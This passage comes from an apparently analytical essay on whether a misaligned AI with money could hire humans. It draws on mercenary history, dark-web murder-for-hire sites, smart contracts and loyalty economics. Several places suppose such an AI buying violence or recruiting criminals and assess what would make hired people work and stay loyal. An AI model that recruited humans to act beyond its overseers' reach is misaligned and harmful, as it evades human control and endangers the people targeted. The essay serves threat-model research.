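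A payer who expects to hire again has a reason to be honest even if no court would enforce the deal. Suppose a payer could save $7,800 by cheating someone, but expects to hire four more people, each for a job worth $2,000 more than it costs. If those people would refuse to work for a known cheat, the payer would lose $8,000 by cheating. Florence gave the English captain John Hawkwood a pension for life in 1375 and employed him for much of the time until his death in 1394, so he and the city could each judge the other by years of past behaviour. This only works if later recruits find out about the cheating, and an anonymous payer who can start again under another name has much less to lose.

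When people could not rely on reputation, they sometimes took hostages. Polybius criticised Carthage for sending away the soldiers' wives and children, whom it could have held to keep the men in check. In Rome, the side that owed the money had to give hostages, and Clement VII handed over several members of his court as security for what he had promised the army. Escrow serves a similar purpose more gently, though on RentAHuman it did nothing for people whom the payer never formally accepted.

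An AI with money could easily copy the advances and escrow. The rest would be harder to offer, at least at first, because the AI would have no taxpayers backing it and no history with the people it wanted to hire.

### Murder-for-hire websites

Buyers and sellers already deal with each other unseen on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their location. Between August 2018 and September 2019, Roddy and Holt collected 24 websites offering killings or other violence, 20 on the dark web and four on the ordinary web. Eighteen required money up front, although some asked for only part of the price. Nine accepted escrow, and three mentioned refunds.

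The sites tried hard to look genuine. Eleven mentioned a military background, seven claimed links to the mafia or criminal life, and five offered to prove that they had done the job. One compared its escrow to a safe with two keys, one for the customer and one for the site. But a customer would have only the site's word that the safe needed both keys, and escrow works only if both sides have independent reason to trust whoever holds the money.

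People who have investigated hitman-for-hire sites have mostly found frauds. A researcher interviewed by the podcast Darknet Diaries examined one that looked like a dark-web drug market, with accounts and escrow, and found no killers behind it. Skopenow, a company that sells investigation software, quotes a message from one site's operators, who wrote that "our site is fake, and we don't have any hitmen" and that they forward orders to the police.

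Roddy and Holt are more cautious. They studied the advertisements without contacting the sellers, and they argue that the sellers' efforts to appear legitimate count against press claims that every such site is fake. This argument is weak because a fraudster has at least as much reason to appear legitimate as a killer does. They also found that the sites charged more for a basic killing than earlier studies had found offline. Customers might be paying extra for anonymity, but in markets for stolen personal data, unusually high prices can be a sign of a seller trying to cheat newcomers.

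Online drug markets also lack courts to enforce deals, yet they have grown substantially. Their customers can examine what arrives, leave a review and buy again from sellers who treated them well. Someone who orders a killing will probably do so only once, can't safely post a review, and can hardly complain to the police if cheated. A seller can therefore take the advance, do nothing and move on to the next customer, which is safer and easier than murder. An AI that tried to buy violence on these sites would probably lose its money.

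Offline, people sometimes succeed in hiring others to commit violence, and personal connections seem to make this possible. Research reviewed by Roddy and Holt found that customers often go through a friend or approach someone they already know. Most of the killers in the cases studied were amateurs. In Australia, most customers paid the full price before the killing, and prices were low for such a serious risk. Roddy and Holt suggest that killers may accept less when they trust the customer, which is what the acceptance condition predicts when p is close to 1.

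*Outsourcing violence*, an article from the risk consultancy S-RM, describes a larger trade in which criminal groups and state-linked proxies buy attacks through chains of intermediaries. The person at the end of the chain has to trust only the recruiter who makes the offer, not the original payer. The attackers are often inexperienced and unfamiliar with the target, so the payer still has reason to doubt that they will do the job well.

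### Contracts that pay automatically

Cryptocurrency might let strangers deal with each other without intermediaries. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that it could help a misaligned AI find collaborators. Their argument depends on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. A smart contract can hold money and send it automatically when set conditions are met. Usually nobody can change the program once it is running, including the person who wrote it.

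A payer who locks a fee into such a contract gives up the chance to cheat later. This directly addresses the commitment problem without requiring the hired person to know anything about the payer. Marino and Juels think these contracts could attract criminals, who tend not to trust one another, as well as honest suppliers who don't realise they are dealing with an AI. Their examples of what AI agents have already done with cryptocurrency are mostly accidents, thefts and speculation, so their claim about hiring remains a prediction.

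If the guarantee worked perfectly, it would raise p to 1. In the earlier example, a payer whom people trusted only 30% would save about $16,300, while one whom they trusted 90% would save about $800. Neither could pay less than $7,000, because the contract wouldn't reduce the risk of arrest. A payer with no reputation would therefore gain the most, and a misaligned AI would probably start without one.

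However, the program needs a way to confirm that the hired person has done the work, a condition Marino and Juels acknowledge. A program on a blockchain can check that a payment has gone through, but it can't verify on its own that someone has repaired a generator or delivered a crate. For that it needs an oracle, a service that supplies information from outside the blockchain. For most physical work, that information has to come from a person or a device on the spot.

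The two sides then have to trust the oracle. If it wrongly reports that the generator is still broken, the repairer gets nothing. If the repairer can bribe the inspector or fake the photograph, the AI pays for work that wasn't done and cannot reverse the payment. A payer who secretly controls the oracle can cheat as easily as before. An independent inspector could solve these problems when the work is legal, as building inspectors already do. For a crime, the inspector would be one more person who could go to the police.

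Collecting the money can also be risky. Marino and Juels list several weaknesses in the guarantee, including that many of the exchanges where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money must check their customers' identities. The companies that issue stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze them. The ledger is also public, which sometimes lets investigators trace who received a payment. Marino and Juels point out that criminals often get around these controls. But a hired person who doubts their own ability to do so will worry that the payment could be frozen or used as evidence against them, and will ask for more money or refuse the job.

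## Whether hired forces do the work they are paid for

Economists distinguish two problems with hiring people. The payer can't tell good recruits from bad ones before hiring them (hidden quality) and can't see how well they work afterwards (hidden effort). Rulers who hired soldiers struggled with both, and they usually got better service when their own people worked alongside the hired soldiers.

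### What the payer cannot see

Suppose half the people who answer an advertisement for guards are trained soldiers, who won't work for less than $5,000 a month, and the other half are impostors, who would take $1,000. A trained soldier is worth $6,000 a month to the payer and an impostor is worth nothing. If the payer can't tell them apart, the average recruit is worth $3,000, which seems the most it should offer, but only impostors would accept that. If it offered $5,000, both groups would accept, and it would lose an average of $2,000 a month per recruit. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example.

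Holden Roberto, who led a movement called the FNLA in Angola's civil war, recruited fighters in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands from November 1975. Sean Cleary describes the results in *Peace Profit or Plunder* (1999), a collection of studies of private armies in Africa. Most of the recruits had very little combat experience, and some had no military training. Two were London street sweepers who went straight from their jobs to the war for $300 a week. The recruits didn't prevent the collapse of the FNLA's forces in the north of the country in February 1976.

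A payer can avoid this by testing recruits or by hiring people whose work someone reliable has already seen. Both methods require help from a person who can recognise a good soldier.

Hidden effort can be put in a similar form to the earlier condition for accepting a job. Suppose that doing the job properly costs a hired person an amount c, which puts a money value on the tiredness and danger involved. The payer catches a slacker with probability m and then withholds pay worth w. A person who cares only about money will work properly if

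m·w ≥ c

If a guard would give up $600 a month to avoid staying alert all night, and would lose $3,000 of pay if caught slacking, the payer has to catch at least one slacker in five to deter slacking. A payer who catches only one in twenty would have to put $12,000 of pay at risk. A soldier who does the job also risks dying, and might give up more to avoid that than any sum the payer could offer.

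A payer who can't watch the work can pay for results instead. But results depend partly on luck, so people will want extra money for the risk of failing through no fault of their own. The payer may also be able to measure only some parts of a job, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding those parts can draw effort away from the rest. A courier paid by the delivery will hurry, for example, and may handle the parcels roughly. Sometimes the payer does better with a flat wage, even though it gives people less reason to work hard.

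### Machiavelli's case against mercenaries

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* around 1513, after nearly twenty years in which French and Spanish armies had fought over Italy. In chapter 12 he blames the country's ruin on its reliance on mercenaries, whom he calls disunited, ambitious, undisciplined and disloyal. He argues that only a small wage keeps them in the field, which is not enough to make them willing to die for their employer. He says they gladly serve him in peacetime but run away when war comes.

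Machiavelli also accuses the captains, known as condottieri, of making war comfortable for themselves. He says they took prisoners rather than killing each other, avoided night attacks on towns, and didn't campaign in winter. Captains on both sides made their living from war, so they shared an interest in keeping it safe.

Machiavelli thought a mercenary captain was a danger to his employer whether or not he was competent. An incompetent captain would lose the war, and a capable one would seek power for himself, either by turning on his employer or by attacking others against his employer's wishes. One of his examples is the Count of Carmagnola, who won victories for Venice against Milan and then seemed to lose interest in fighting. The Venetians expected no more victories under him but feared that if they dismissed him they would lose what he had gained, so they executed him in 1432. They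 couldn't be sure whether he had been holding back or was just a cautious general in a difficult campaign.

In Chapter 13, Machiavelli says he thinks auxiliaries, troops borrowed from another ruler, are even more dangerous than mercenaries, because they arrive united and already obey someone else. He recommends an army of the ruler's own subjects instead of either. The citizen militia he had organised for Florence broke in 1512 when Spanish troops attacked the nearby town of Prato, and the Florentine republic fell soon afterwards.

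Historians have since found that many condottieri served much better than Machiavelli allowed. Michael Mallett, in *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974), describes how fifteenth-century Venice and Milan kept captains on through peacetime and gave some of them land, so the captains had something to lose. Venice also sent civilian commissioners into the field with its armies, which gave it its own source of information about what the captains were doing. William Caferro, working from fourteenth-century Florentine records, found that many hired soldiers returned repeatedly to the city's service. Machiavelli's evidence about foreign armies also weakens his case, since the French army that invaded Italy in 1494 included thousands of Swiss mercenaries.

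The historians' reply applies mainly to soldiers with steady contracts. Caferro's work on Siena shows how mercenary companies without an employer extorted money from the city and raided its countryside. The reply also applies best to rich employers. Venice could afford to keep captains for years and replace the bad ones, so those who lasted were the ones who had served well. Machiavelli's warning still applies to an employer who hires in a hurry for one war and has nobody in the camp to report back.

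### Executive Outcomes in Angola

The South African company Executive Outcomes is the best-known modern case of a hired force that did what its clients wanted. Eeben Barlow, a former officer in the apartheid-era army, founded it in 1989. He hired mostly from the special forces and other units he and his colleagues had served in. One of these was 32 Battalion, where Barlow had been second-in-command of the reconnaissance wing. Because the recruiters already knew the men or their units, they could usually tell how good a soldier was before hiring him.

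In early 1993 the Angolan government was losing to the rebel movement UNITA. The British oil businessman Anthony Buckingham hired Barlow to recapture oil installations at Soyo, on the northern coast. The journalist Khareen Pech, in *Peace Profit or Plunder*, reports that the company could raise only half the men requested. They expected an easy job but met a pitched battle. Three died, and more than two dozen left within days. The others took Soyo with the support of two Angolan battalions, but UNITA retook it after they withdrew.

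The government was impressed enough to offer a larger contract that September, worth about $40 million a year, for the company to train 5,000 soldiers and 30 pilots and direct operations at the front. The company sent around 500 men at first. Its spokesmen denied that its men fought, but Cleary gives plenty of evidence that they flew bombing missions, carried out raids in small units, and at least once commanded an armoured assault.

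UNITA effectively controlled about four-fifths of Angola when the contract began. In 1994 the army retook the town of N'dalatando, the diamond fields at Cafunfo and, in November, the cities of Huambo and Uíge. The two sides signed a peace agreement, the Lusaka Protocol, that month.

The company had a lot of help. Angola supplied most of the troops, and General João de Matos was already reorganising them with Portuguese assistance. The government had oil revenue to spend on weapons, and Cleary accepts an estimate that it had bought $2 billion of new equipment by October 1994, about fifty times the company's annual fee. The United Nations had banned sales of arms and fuel to UNITA, and for perhaps the first three months of the contract UNITA observed a ceasefire that the government ignored. Five hundred skilled men probably made the army much more effective, but they could not have retaken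 those cities on their own.

The government could also check the work well. Angola's general staff planned campaigns with the company's officers, and Angolan special forces took part in some of its raids. Anyone could see whether a town had changed hands. The main contract ran for a year at a time, so the government could have let it lapse if the results were poor.

This work may not have brought peace. The company claimed that it had forced Savimbi to negotiate, but he proposed a ceasefire in August 1993, about a month before the company signed the contract. Cleary argues that the company prolonged the war by giving the government hope of winning. The government had sent representatives to peace talks four times between November 1992 and April 1993, then lost interest. However, Britain and Russia had also announced that they would resume arms sales to Angola, so the government might have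 fought on without the company. Cleary estimates that perhaps 200,000 Angolans died in 1994 alone, and the contract did not require the company to prevent those deaths.

The company formally withdrew in January 1996 under American pressure, although some of its officers boasted privately that enough men had stayed behind for essential tasks. The peace held until December 1998, when the government attacked UNITA's strongholds and the war resumed.

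### Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone

By early 1995 a rebel group called the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) was close to Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and had overrun the mines that provided most of the government's foreign currency. The army was of little use because its soldiers looted and mined diamonds much as the rebels did. People called them "sobels", soldiers by day and rebels by night. The military government first hired a company that employed Gurkhas, but the company left after the rebels killed its commander.

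Buckingham and a colleague then introduced the government to Executive Outcomes. Ian Douglas, a retired Canadian general, describes the contract in *Peace Profit or Plunder*. The company would supply 150 to 200 equipped men with helicopter support for $2 million a month. Fifty men arrived in May 1995 and about 130 more some six months later. In December the government agreed to pay for another 200 during the coming elections, which may explain why the Militias Guidebook gives a figure of about 350.

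The firm trained a few companies of government soldiers and helped them break the siege of Freetown within ten days. Together they drove the rebels out of the main diamond area a few days after attacking it in June, and destroyed an important rebel base in December. The firm located rebel camps through reconnaissance and radio interception, pinned the rebels down with mortar and helicopter fire, then landed assault troops. The rebels had perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 fighters, of whom only 500 or 600 formed a hard core, and many of the others had joined under threat of death. More than 1,000 people deserted the rebels during the fighting around Freetown.

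Sierra Leone's government supplied infantry but could do little to supervise the company. The company ran intelligence and communications for the joint headquarters, so the government depended on it for much of its information about the war. The army could capture places with the company's help but couldn't be trusted to hold them, and the company had to guard the mines itself. The company's most useful local partners were the Kamajors, a militia of traditional hunters, who knew the forest and reported where the rebels were.

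Mining interests provided a different kind of check on the security company's work. Branch Energy, Buckingham's mining company, negotiated the security contract and, at about the same time, a 25-year lease on diamond deposits estimated to be worth $1.2 billion. The lease would be worth little unless someone cleared the rebels from the area. Douglas found it hard to prove a formal business link between Branch Energy and the security company, although Pech traces shared directors and offices in London. If Barlow and his colleagues expected a share of the diamonds, they had a strong reason to do the job well where the diamonds were, but less reason to do it well elsewhere. Pech reports that the security company's air attacks on rebel areas killed civilians, and she argues that operations meant to recover minerals for mining companies could not bring peace.

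This interest in the mines may also explain why the company kept working when it wasn't being paid. The government paid nothing between May and November 1995. It had promised half the taxes from a titanium mine, but the mine stayed closed, and the company reportedly covered its costs with profits from Angola. The company threatened to leave, then agreed to write off $2.4 million and accept instalments. Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, the civilian president elected in 1996, later cut the monthly payments to $1.2 million and eventually to $700,000. The company says it received $15.7 million of the $35.3 million it was due. Pech puts the share at less than a third.

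The country held elections in February and March 1996, and the rebels signed a peace accord that November. At their insistence, the accord required the company to leave within five weeks. It withdrew in January 1997, predicting that Kabbah would fall. On 25 May soldiers overthrew him and invited the rebels into government. Looting and shelling during the coup killed as many as 200 people in Freetown. Pech notes that some soldiers the company had trained took part in the coup.

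Howe and Urell (1998), in *African Security in the Post Cold War Era*, contrast the company's quick successes with the record of ECOMOG, the Nigerian-led regional force that they think prolonged the war in neighbouring Liberia. Nigerian troops also replaced the company in Sierra Leone. By December 1998 the force there had grown to about 12,000, but the rebels were again threatening Freetown. The comparison makes the company look better than it should, since by then much of the old army had joined the rebels. The coup also shows that the company had changed little in Sierra Leone's politics. It protected the government while it stayed, but the soldiers it had been hired to support then overthrew Kabbah.

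### Whether private companies shorten wars

Political scientists have compared larger numbers of wars to learn what hired forces usually achieve, since two famous campaigns can't show this. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2013), in *Private Military Companies, Opportunities, and Termination of Civil Wars in Africa*, studied African civil wars between 1990 and 2008. They started from the problem that a client can't easily see how hard a company is working. A company paid by the month earns more if the war continues, and a client with no alternative can't easily punish it for prolonging the war. Competition should help, because a client can replace a slow company with a rival. Payment in mining rights should help too, since mines make more money in peacetime.

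They tested the first idea by checking whether more competition among the companies a government hired went with a higher chance that the war would end. In wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, it did. *Local Competition and PMSCs' Behavior in Civil Wars*, a chapter of their 2020 book, measures competition by the number of companies in the conflict zone. The chapter suggests that rival companies watch each other in the field, which puts pressure on all of them to do what they promised.

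Sierra Leone is a weaker case for this theory than the number of companies there suggests. In *Reassessing private military and security company (PMSC) 'competition' in civil war*, Faulkner, Lambert and Powell (2019) found that the companies were rarely in direct competition and were usually subsidiaries working together. LifeGuard, for example, which took over guarding the mines, was an offshoot of Executive Outcomes. A count of companies would wrongly treat them as rivals watching each other.

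Other researchers have repeated the analysis with different data. *The Private Security Events Database* (Avant and Neu, 2019) records events involving private companies in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia from 1990 to 2012. Its reanalysis of the African wars confirmed that wars with private companies tended to be shorter, but questioned the explanation. *The Commercial Military Actor Database* (Petersohn, Gottwick and colleagues, 2022) extends the record to civil wars outside Europe from 1980 to 2016 and adds mercenary groups that were not companies. It concludes that studies which omit those groups give an incomplete picture of how hired forces affect wars. *Private military companies in Africa* reports no relationship between the presence of a company and the length of a war.

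Even a consistent correlation would be hard to interpret, because companies choose which wars to join. In a hypothetical set of twenty wars, hired forces make no difference. Ten of the wars are easy to win and last three years each, and the other ten last nine. Companies prefer clients who are likely to survive and pay, so they join eight of the easy wars and only two of the hard ones. The wars they join last 4.2 years on average, while the wars they avoid last 7.8. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that hiring a company shortened a war by 3.6 years.

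The bias can also run the other way. Some governments hire only when they are desperate, and a long war leaves more time for companies to arrive. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as a country's wealth or the number of rebel groups, but a company's private judgement about its client's chances is much harder to record. A company's effect can also be hard to separate from other changes. In Angola, Executive Outcomes arrived at about the same time as $2 billion of weapons and an embargo on the other side, so researchers using a data set that records only the company would attribute the effects of all three to it.

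According to *Buying peace?* (2019), companies that take part in combat can make the later peace less stable, because they affect how strong the rebels think the government is. If the company leaves, the rebels may decide they would do better in another war. However, Radziszewski and Akcinaroglu (2020), in *Private Military & Security Companies, Conflict Complexity, and Peace Duration*, found that where companies had intervened, training helped peace last after wars with few rebel groups and no terrorism. The benefit faded when the rebels were more divided or used terrorist tactics.

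So the statistics give a payer little reason to expect that hiring more companies will make them work harder. They are even less informative about payers other than governments, since the main finding concerns companies that governments hired.

### American contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States had far more money and staff than Angola or Sierra Leone, but it hired so many contractors that it lost track of much of their work. At times it had more contractors than troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2008 Congress set up the independent Commission on Wartime Contracting to examine the results. The commission's final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011), estimated that waste and fraud had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion, out of about $206 billion in spending on contracts and grants from the 2002 financial year to the end of 2011.

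That is between 15% and 29% of the total. When the Commission presented its findings, one of its chairmen put the share at 10 to 20%, which doesn't match the Commission's figures. Breaking Defense's *Shays Challenges Super Committee to Fix War Contracting* (2011) also quotes Dov Zakheim, a commissioner and former chief financial officer of the Defense Department, who thought the true loss was closer to $60 billion.

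The estimate covers construction, logistics and training as well as armed guards. It includes money lost to bad work and fraud, but the Commission also counted a project as wasteful if it didn't suit the country or if nobody could maintain it later. Contractors could build exactly what the government had ordered and still add to the total, so the estimate doesn't measure how often hired people shirked.

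The Commission blamed much of the loss on poor oversight. Between 1992 and 2009, the number of federal contract specialists rose by only 3%, while contracting grew enormously. Agencies sometimes hired contractors to manage other contractors, which created conflicts of interest. The Commission recommended that the government train its own staff to go to war zones and supervise the work. It also wanted officials to consider the risks before contracting out a job, and to stop using private guards for some tasks.

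### The Afghan trucking contract

The $2.16 billion contract to supply American bases in Afghanistan is the clearest example of a job done well by one measure and badly by others. It was divided among eight companies and paid for 6,000 to 8,000 truck journeys a month, which carried more than 70% of the goods that reached American troops in the field. Each company had to arrange its own protection, and a convoy of 300 trucks from Kabul to Kandahar might travel with 400 to 500 armed guards.

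*Warlord, Inc* (2010), a report by the majority staff of the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, acknowledges that the trucking companies supplied almost all the bases and rarely needed help from American soldiers. The staff spent six months investigating how the companies did this, interviewing 31 witnesses and collecting more than 25,000 pages of documents from the companies and the Defense Department.

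A congressional investigation found that US-funded trucking companies in Afghanistan were paying tens of millions of dollars a year to warlords who controlled the roads. The warlords provided guards, but companies that didn't pay believed they were more likely to be attacked. Type Investigations' *Congressional Investigation Confirms US Funds Afghan Warlords* (2010) reports that one of these commanders, known as Ruhullah, had a private army of 600. The payments made such men more powerful at the expense of the Afghan government, which the United States was spending money and lives to strengthen. Guards also fired into villages as they passed. An American officer stopped two convoys and threatened to have the guards banned from NATO work, but he said he hadn't been able to carry out the threat.

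The payments to warlords are well documented, and some of the money may have reached the Taliban. Type Investigations quotes a contractor who put the going rate at $500 a truck from Kandahar to Herat and $50 from Kabul to Ghazni. Many people in the business believed the warlords paid insurgents to let convoys through, but the subcommittee's staff found no direct evidence of such payments, and several witnesses denied them.

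The army unit that managed the contract could check whether goods had arrived, but one of its officers said it had "zero visibility" into the subcontractors. For security reasons, the guards couldn't enter the bases and met the trucks outside, often miles away. The unit relied on reports from the eight companies, whose managers seldom travelled with the convoys and relied in turn on Afghan trucking firms. Many of those firms passed the work on to others. In December 2009, one company sent officials two different lists of its security providers within three weeks.

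The eight companies were supposed to keep the government informed, and some of them did report the protection payments in meetings, emails and presentations, warning that the money was going to warlords and insurgents. The warnings had little effect. The logistics officers saw their job as getting supplies to the bases, and the supplies were arriving.

Better supervision would have required soldiers on the roads. The commander of the army unit said that sending his own people to watch them "would have been a combat mission". During its occupation of Afghanistan in the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a large part of its army to protect its supply lines, and the United States had hired contractors partly to avoid doing the same. The Angolan government could watch Executive Outcomes with little extra effort because its own soldiers were already fighting in the same places. A payer with no soldiers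 would be less able to supervise than the American logistics officers, who could at least count the trucks as they came through the gate.

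## When hired people quit, switch sides or turn on the payer

A hired person who defects can do far more damage than one who works badly and wastes the payer's money. Defection takes four forms: quitting, informing, changing sides and attacking the payer. A payer can usually replace people who leave quietly. More than two dozen of Executive Outcomes' men quit within days of the fight at Soyo, and the company carried on without them. An informer is more dangerous, because one person can expose everyone else. Fighters who change sides take their weapons and knowledge to the enemy. Those who attack the payer, as Carthage's unpaid soldiers did, may destroy it.

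The French captured Ludovico Sforza, the Duke of Milan, in April 1500 after his hired soldiers quit and one of them informed on him. A French army had trapped him at Novara, and his Swiss mercenaries refused to fight the Swiss on the French side. The French agreed to let the mercenaries go home. Sforza tried to leave with them, disguised as a common soldier, but one of them pointed him out for a reward.

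### What a steady job is worth

Economists have studied a milder version of this problem. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) examines how to keep police and other officials from taking bribes. It proposes, in part, paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies similar reasoning to workers who slack off. The threat of dismissal doesn't deter someone who can immediately get an equally good job.

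The same reasoning gives a simple condition for loyalty. A hired person who cares only about money will stay while

(w − r)·δ/(1 − δ) > B

The monthly pay is w and r is what the person could earn elsewhere, so w − r is the premium for working for this payer. B is the gain from betrayal, and δ is the weight the person puts on next month's income compared with this month's. It is lower for people who are impatient or doubt that the job will last. Next month's premium is worth (w − r)·δ to the person now, the following month's is worth (w − r)·δ², and so on. These amounts add up to the left side of the condition.

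Suppose a guard earns a premium of $2,000 a month. The job is worth $38,000 to him at δ = 0.95 and only $2,000 at δ = 0.5, so a $100,000 reward for information would be enough to get him to inform on his employer in either case.

| Weight on next month (δ) | Value of a $2,000 premium | Monthly premium needed to match a $100,000 reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | $198,000 | $1,010 |
| 0.95 | $38,000 | $5,260 |
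| 0.9 | $18,000 | $11,100 |
| 0.5 | $2,000 | $100,000 |

Short jobs are therefore the least secure. An arsonist hired for one night has no future months' pay to lose, so only fear or money the payer still owes him can outweigh a reward. Shapiro and Stiglitz likewise found that firms must pay more to workers who will probably leave soon, since they "might as well cheat on the firm". A fixed contract also gives the guard less reason to stay loyal as it nears its end. At δ = 0.95, his premium is worth about $10,100 when six monthly payments remain and $1,900 when one remains.

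A payer could hold back some of the wages until the end of the contract. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, compare the withheld pay to a trust fund that a worker forfeits by cheating. The fund starts out empty, so it deters cheating late in a contract but not at the beginning. If the payer keeps back $1,000 a month, a guard has only $1,000 to lose after the first month, compared with $24,000 after two years. An upfront deposit from the worker would solve this, but employers rarely ask for one, and people would hesitate to leave one with someone they didn't trust. Withheld wages are also a weaker deterrent when workers doubt that the payer will hand them over.

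The loyalty condition also assumes that a traitor loses the job, but an informer might keep collecting wages while talking to the police. If the payer had only a one-in-five chance of finding out, the guard's expected loss from betrayal would fall from $38,000 to $7,600. The payer must therefore pay more for loyalty when monitoring is poor, just as it must for effort.

Field studies that Olken describes in *Corruption Lecture* partly support the theory. During a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires in 1996, the prices that public hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% while monitoring was most intense. Better-paid purchasing officers obtained lower prices only later, when monitoring had eased but not stopped. In an Indian employment programme, officials stole less from one type of project when another type offered them more to steal in future, apparently because they didn't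 want to lose that opportunity. Officials with a public salary differ greatly from armed guards with a secret employer, but the results suggest that good wages do little to keep people loyal unless somebody also monitors them.

### Companies that changed sides

Florence granted John Hawkwood a life pension as part of a protection payment, and the pension later helped the city keep him. Hawkwood had come to Italy with the White Company, one of the free companies. These were bands of soldiers who hired themselves out and lived by plunder between contracts. Many of the White Company's men had lost their work when England and France made peace in 1360. Before crossing the Alps, the company extorted 100,000 florins from the pope at Avignon.

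In 1364 the company was fighting for Pisa against Florence when the Florentines offered its men money to leave. Most accepted, but Hawkwood stayed with Pisa. By 1375 he was working for Pope Gregory XI, who had fallen behind on his pay. When the pope made a truce with Milan, Hawkwood's soldiers had no war to fight and moved towards Tuscany. Florence paid them 130,000 florins to promise not to attack for five years, and granted Hawkwood the pension.

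Florence and the pope went to war soon afterwards. Hawkwood stayed in the pope's service while he held a pension from Florence, and his troops took part in a massacre of civilians at Cesena in February 1377. A few months later he joined the alliance of Florence and Milan, and married a daughter of Milan's ruler.

The Florentine payments show that an opponent can sometimes neutralise a hired force for much less than a war would cost. In 1375 Florence needed Hawkwood only to leave it alone, not to fight the pope. He could accept without openly breaking with his employer, so he avoided most of the usual danger of betrayal. Even so, Florence was willing to employ him for years. A captain who changed employers between contracts could keep his reputation, but one who did so in the middle of a battle would probably have found it harder to get work.

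Soldiers also changed their behaviour for reasons unrelated to money. At the battle of Canturino in 1363, Hungarians in a rival company refused to fight the Hungarians in the White Company and left the field. Their commander died in the defeat. A payer that knows exactly what it offers its soldiers can still know very little about their ties to the other side.

### Wallenstein and the emperor

A payer who hires through an intermediary also has to worry about the intermediary's loyalty. In 1625 the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II, needed an army he couldn't afford. Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who had grown rich on confiscated estates, offered to raise one. The financier Hans de Witte lent him money, colonels used their own funds to recruit regiments, and the troops collected payments from the territory they occupied. De Witte and the colonels looked to Wallenstein for repayment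 rather than to the emperor. Ferdinand later gave Wallenstein the duchy of Mecklenburg, partly to repay him.

German princes feared Wallenstein's growing power and persuaded Emperor Ferdinand to dismiss him in 1630. Wallenstein did not resist, but de Witte could no longer service his debts and killed himself that year. The Swedes then won a series of victories, and by 1632 Ferdinand had to put Wallenstein back in command on generous terms.

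In 1633 Wallenstein negotiated with the emperor's enemies and ignored some of the emperor's orders. Historians disagree about whether he was plotting treason or trying to arrange a peace he thought the emperor needed. In January 1634 nearly fifty of his senior officers signed a pledge to stand by him. Many feared that if he fell they would lose the money they had put into their regiments.

The emperor secretly dismissed Wallenstein, released the officers from their duty to obey him, and offered a pardon to nearly all those who had signed. Over the following weeks several leading commanders went over to the emperor. Wallenstein fled to the town of Eger with a small force, hoping to join the Swedes. On 25 February Irish and Scottish officers there killed his closest associates at dinner, then killed him in his lodgings. The emperor rewarded them with property he confiscated from the victims'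 families.

The officers' pledge to Wallenstein lasted about six weeks. Their investments tied them to him only while he seemed most likely to get them repaid. Once Emperor Ferdinand turned against him, Wallenstein could offer neither repayment nor a pardon. Ferdinand won the army back by dealing directly with the men under Wallenstein, his intermediary. They knew who Ferdinand was and accepted his right to command. A payer whose identity only the intermediary knew could not have done this.

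### The Wagner mutiny

Wagner, Russia's best-known private military company, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. The Russian state largely funded it, although Russian law forbids such companies. Its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was a caterer with personal ties to President Vladimir Putin. During the battle for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, he publicly accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of denying his men ammunition.

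In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have put the company under the army's command and greatly reduced Prigozhin's power. He refused and tried unsuccessfully to get around the order. The ministry had cut his δ in the loyalty condition, because obedience could preserve his position for only a few more weeks. He still commanded thousands of armed men.

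On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of a deadly missile strike on a Wagner camp. Journalists who examined the video he promoted doubted it was genuine. He announced a "march of justice" to remove Shoigu and Gerasimov. According to Western officials, he had planned to capture both men but had to act early because the security service had discovered the plot.

By the next morning his men had taken the city of Rostov-on-Don, including the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District, without apparent resistance. Several thousand others drove towards Moscow with armoured vehicles and anti-aircraft weapons. They shot down a command aircraft and at least one helicopter, and at least 13 Russian servicemen died. Putin called the uprising treason in a television address. Local authorities dug up roads, and the army prepared to defend the bridges over the River Oka, south of Moscow.

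Many Wagner members learned of the mutiny only when it began, and some didn't know which side to take. Prigozhin seems to have expected part of the regular army to join him, but no major unit did. The security service raided his offices in St Petersburg, and the authorities reportedly threatened the families of Wagner's leaders. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, negotiated a settlement that afternoon. The column turned back about 200 km from Moscow, by Prigozhin's account.

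Under the settlement, prosecutors dropped the charges and Prigozhin was to move to Belarus. His fighters could sign with the defence ministry, go home or follow him there. In July Wagner handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment, and the state began taking over Prigozhin's businesses. He died on 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, when his private jet crashed north-west of Moscow. Wagner's co-founder, Dmitry Utkin, was also on board. Western officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied.

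Russia regained control of Wagner's fighters more easily where its own army was already present. In Syria, Russian commanders summoned Wagner officers to a Russian base while Syrian intelligence cut communications where Wagner operated. The commanders then told the fighters to accept defense ministry contracts at lower pay or leave, and flew out the dozens who refused.

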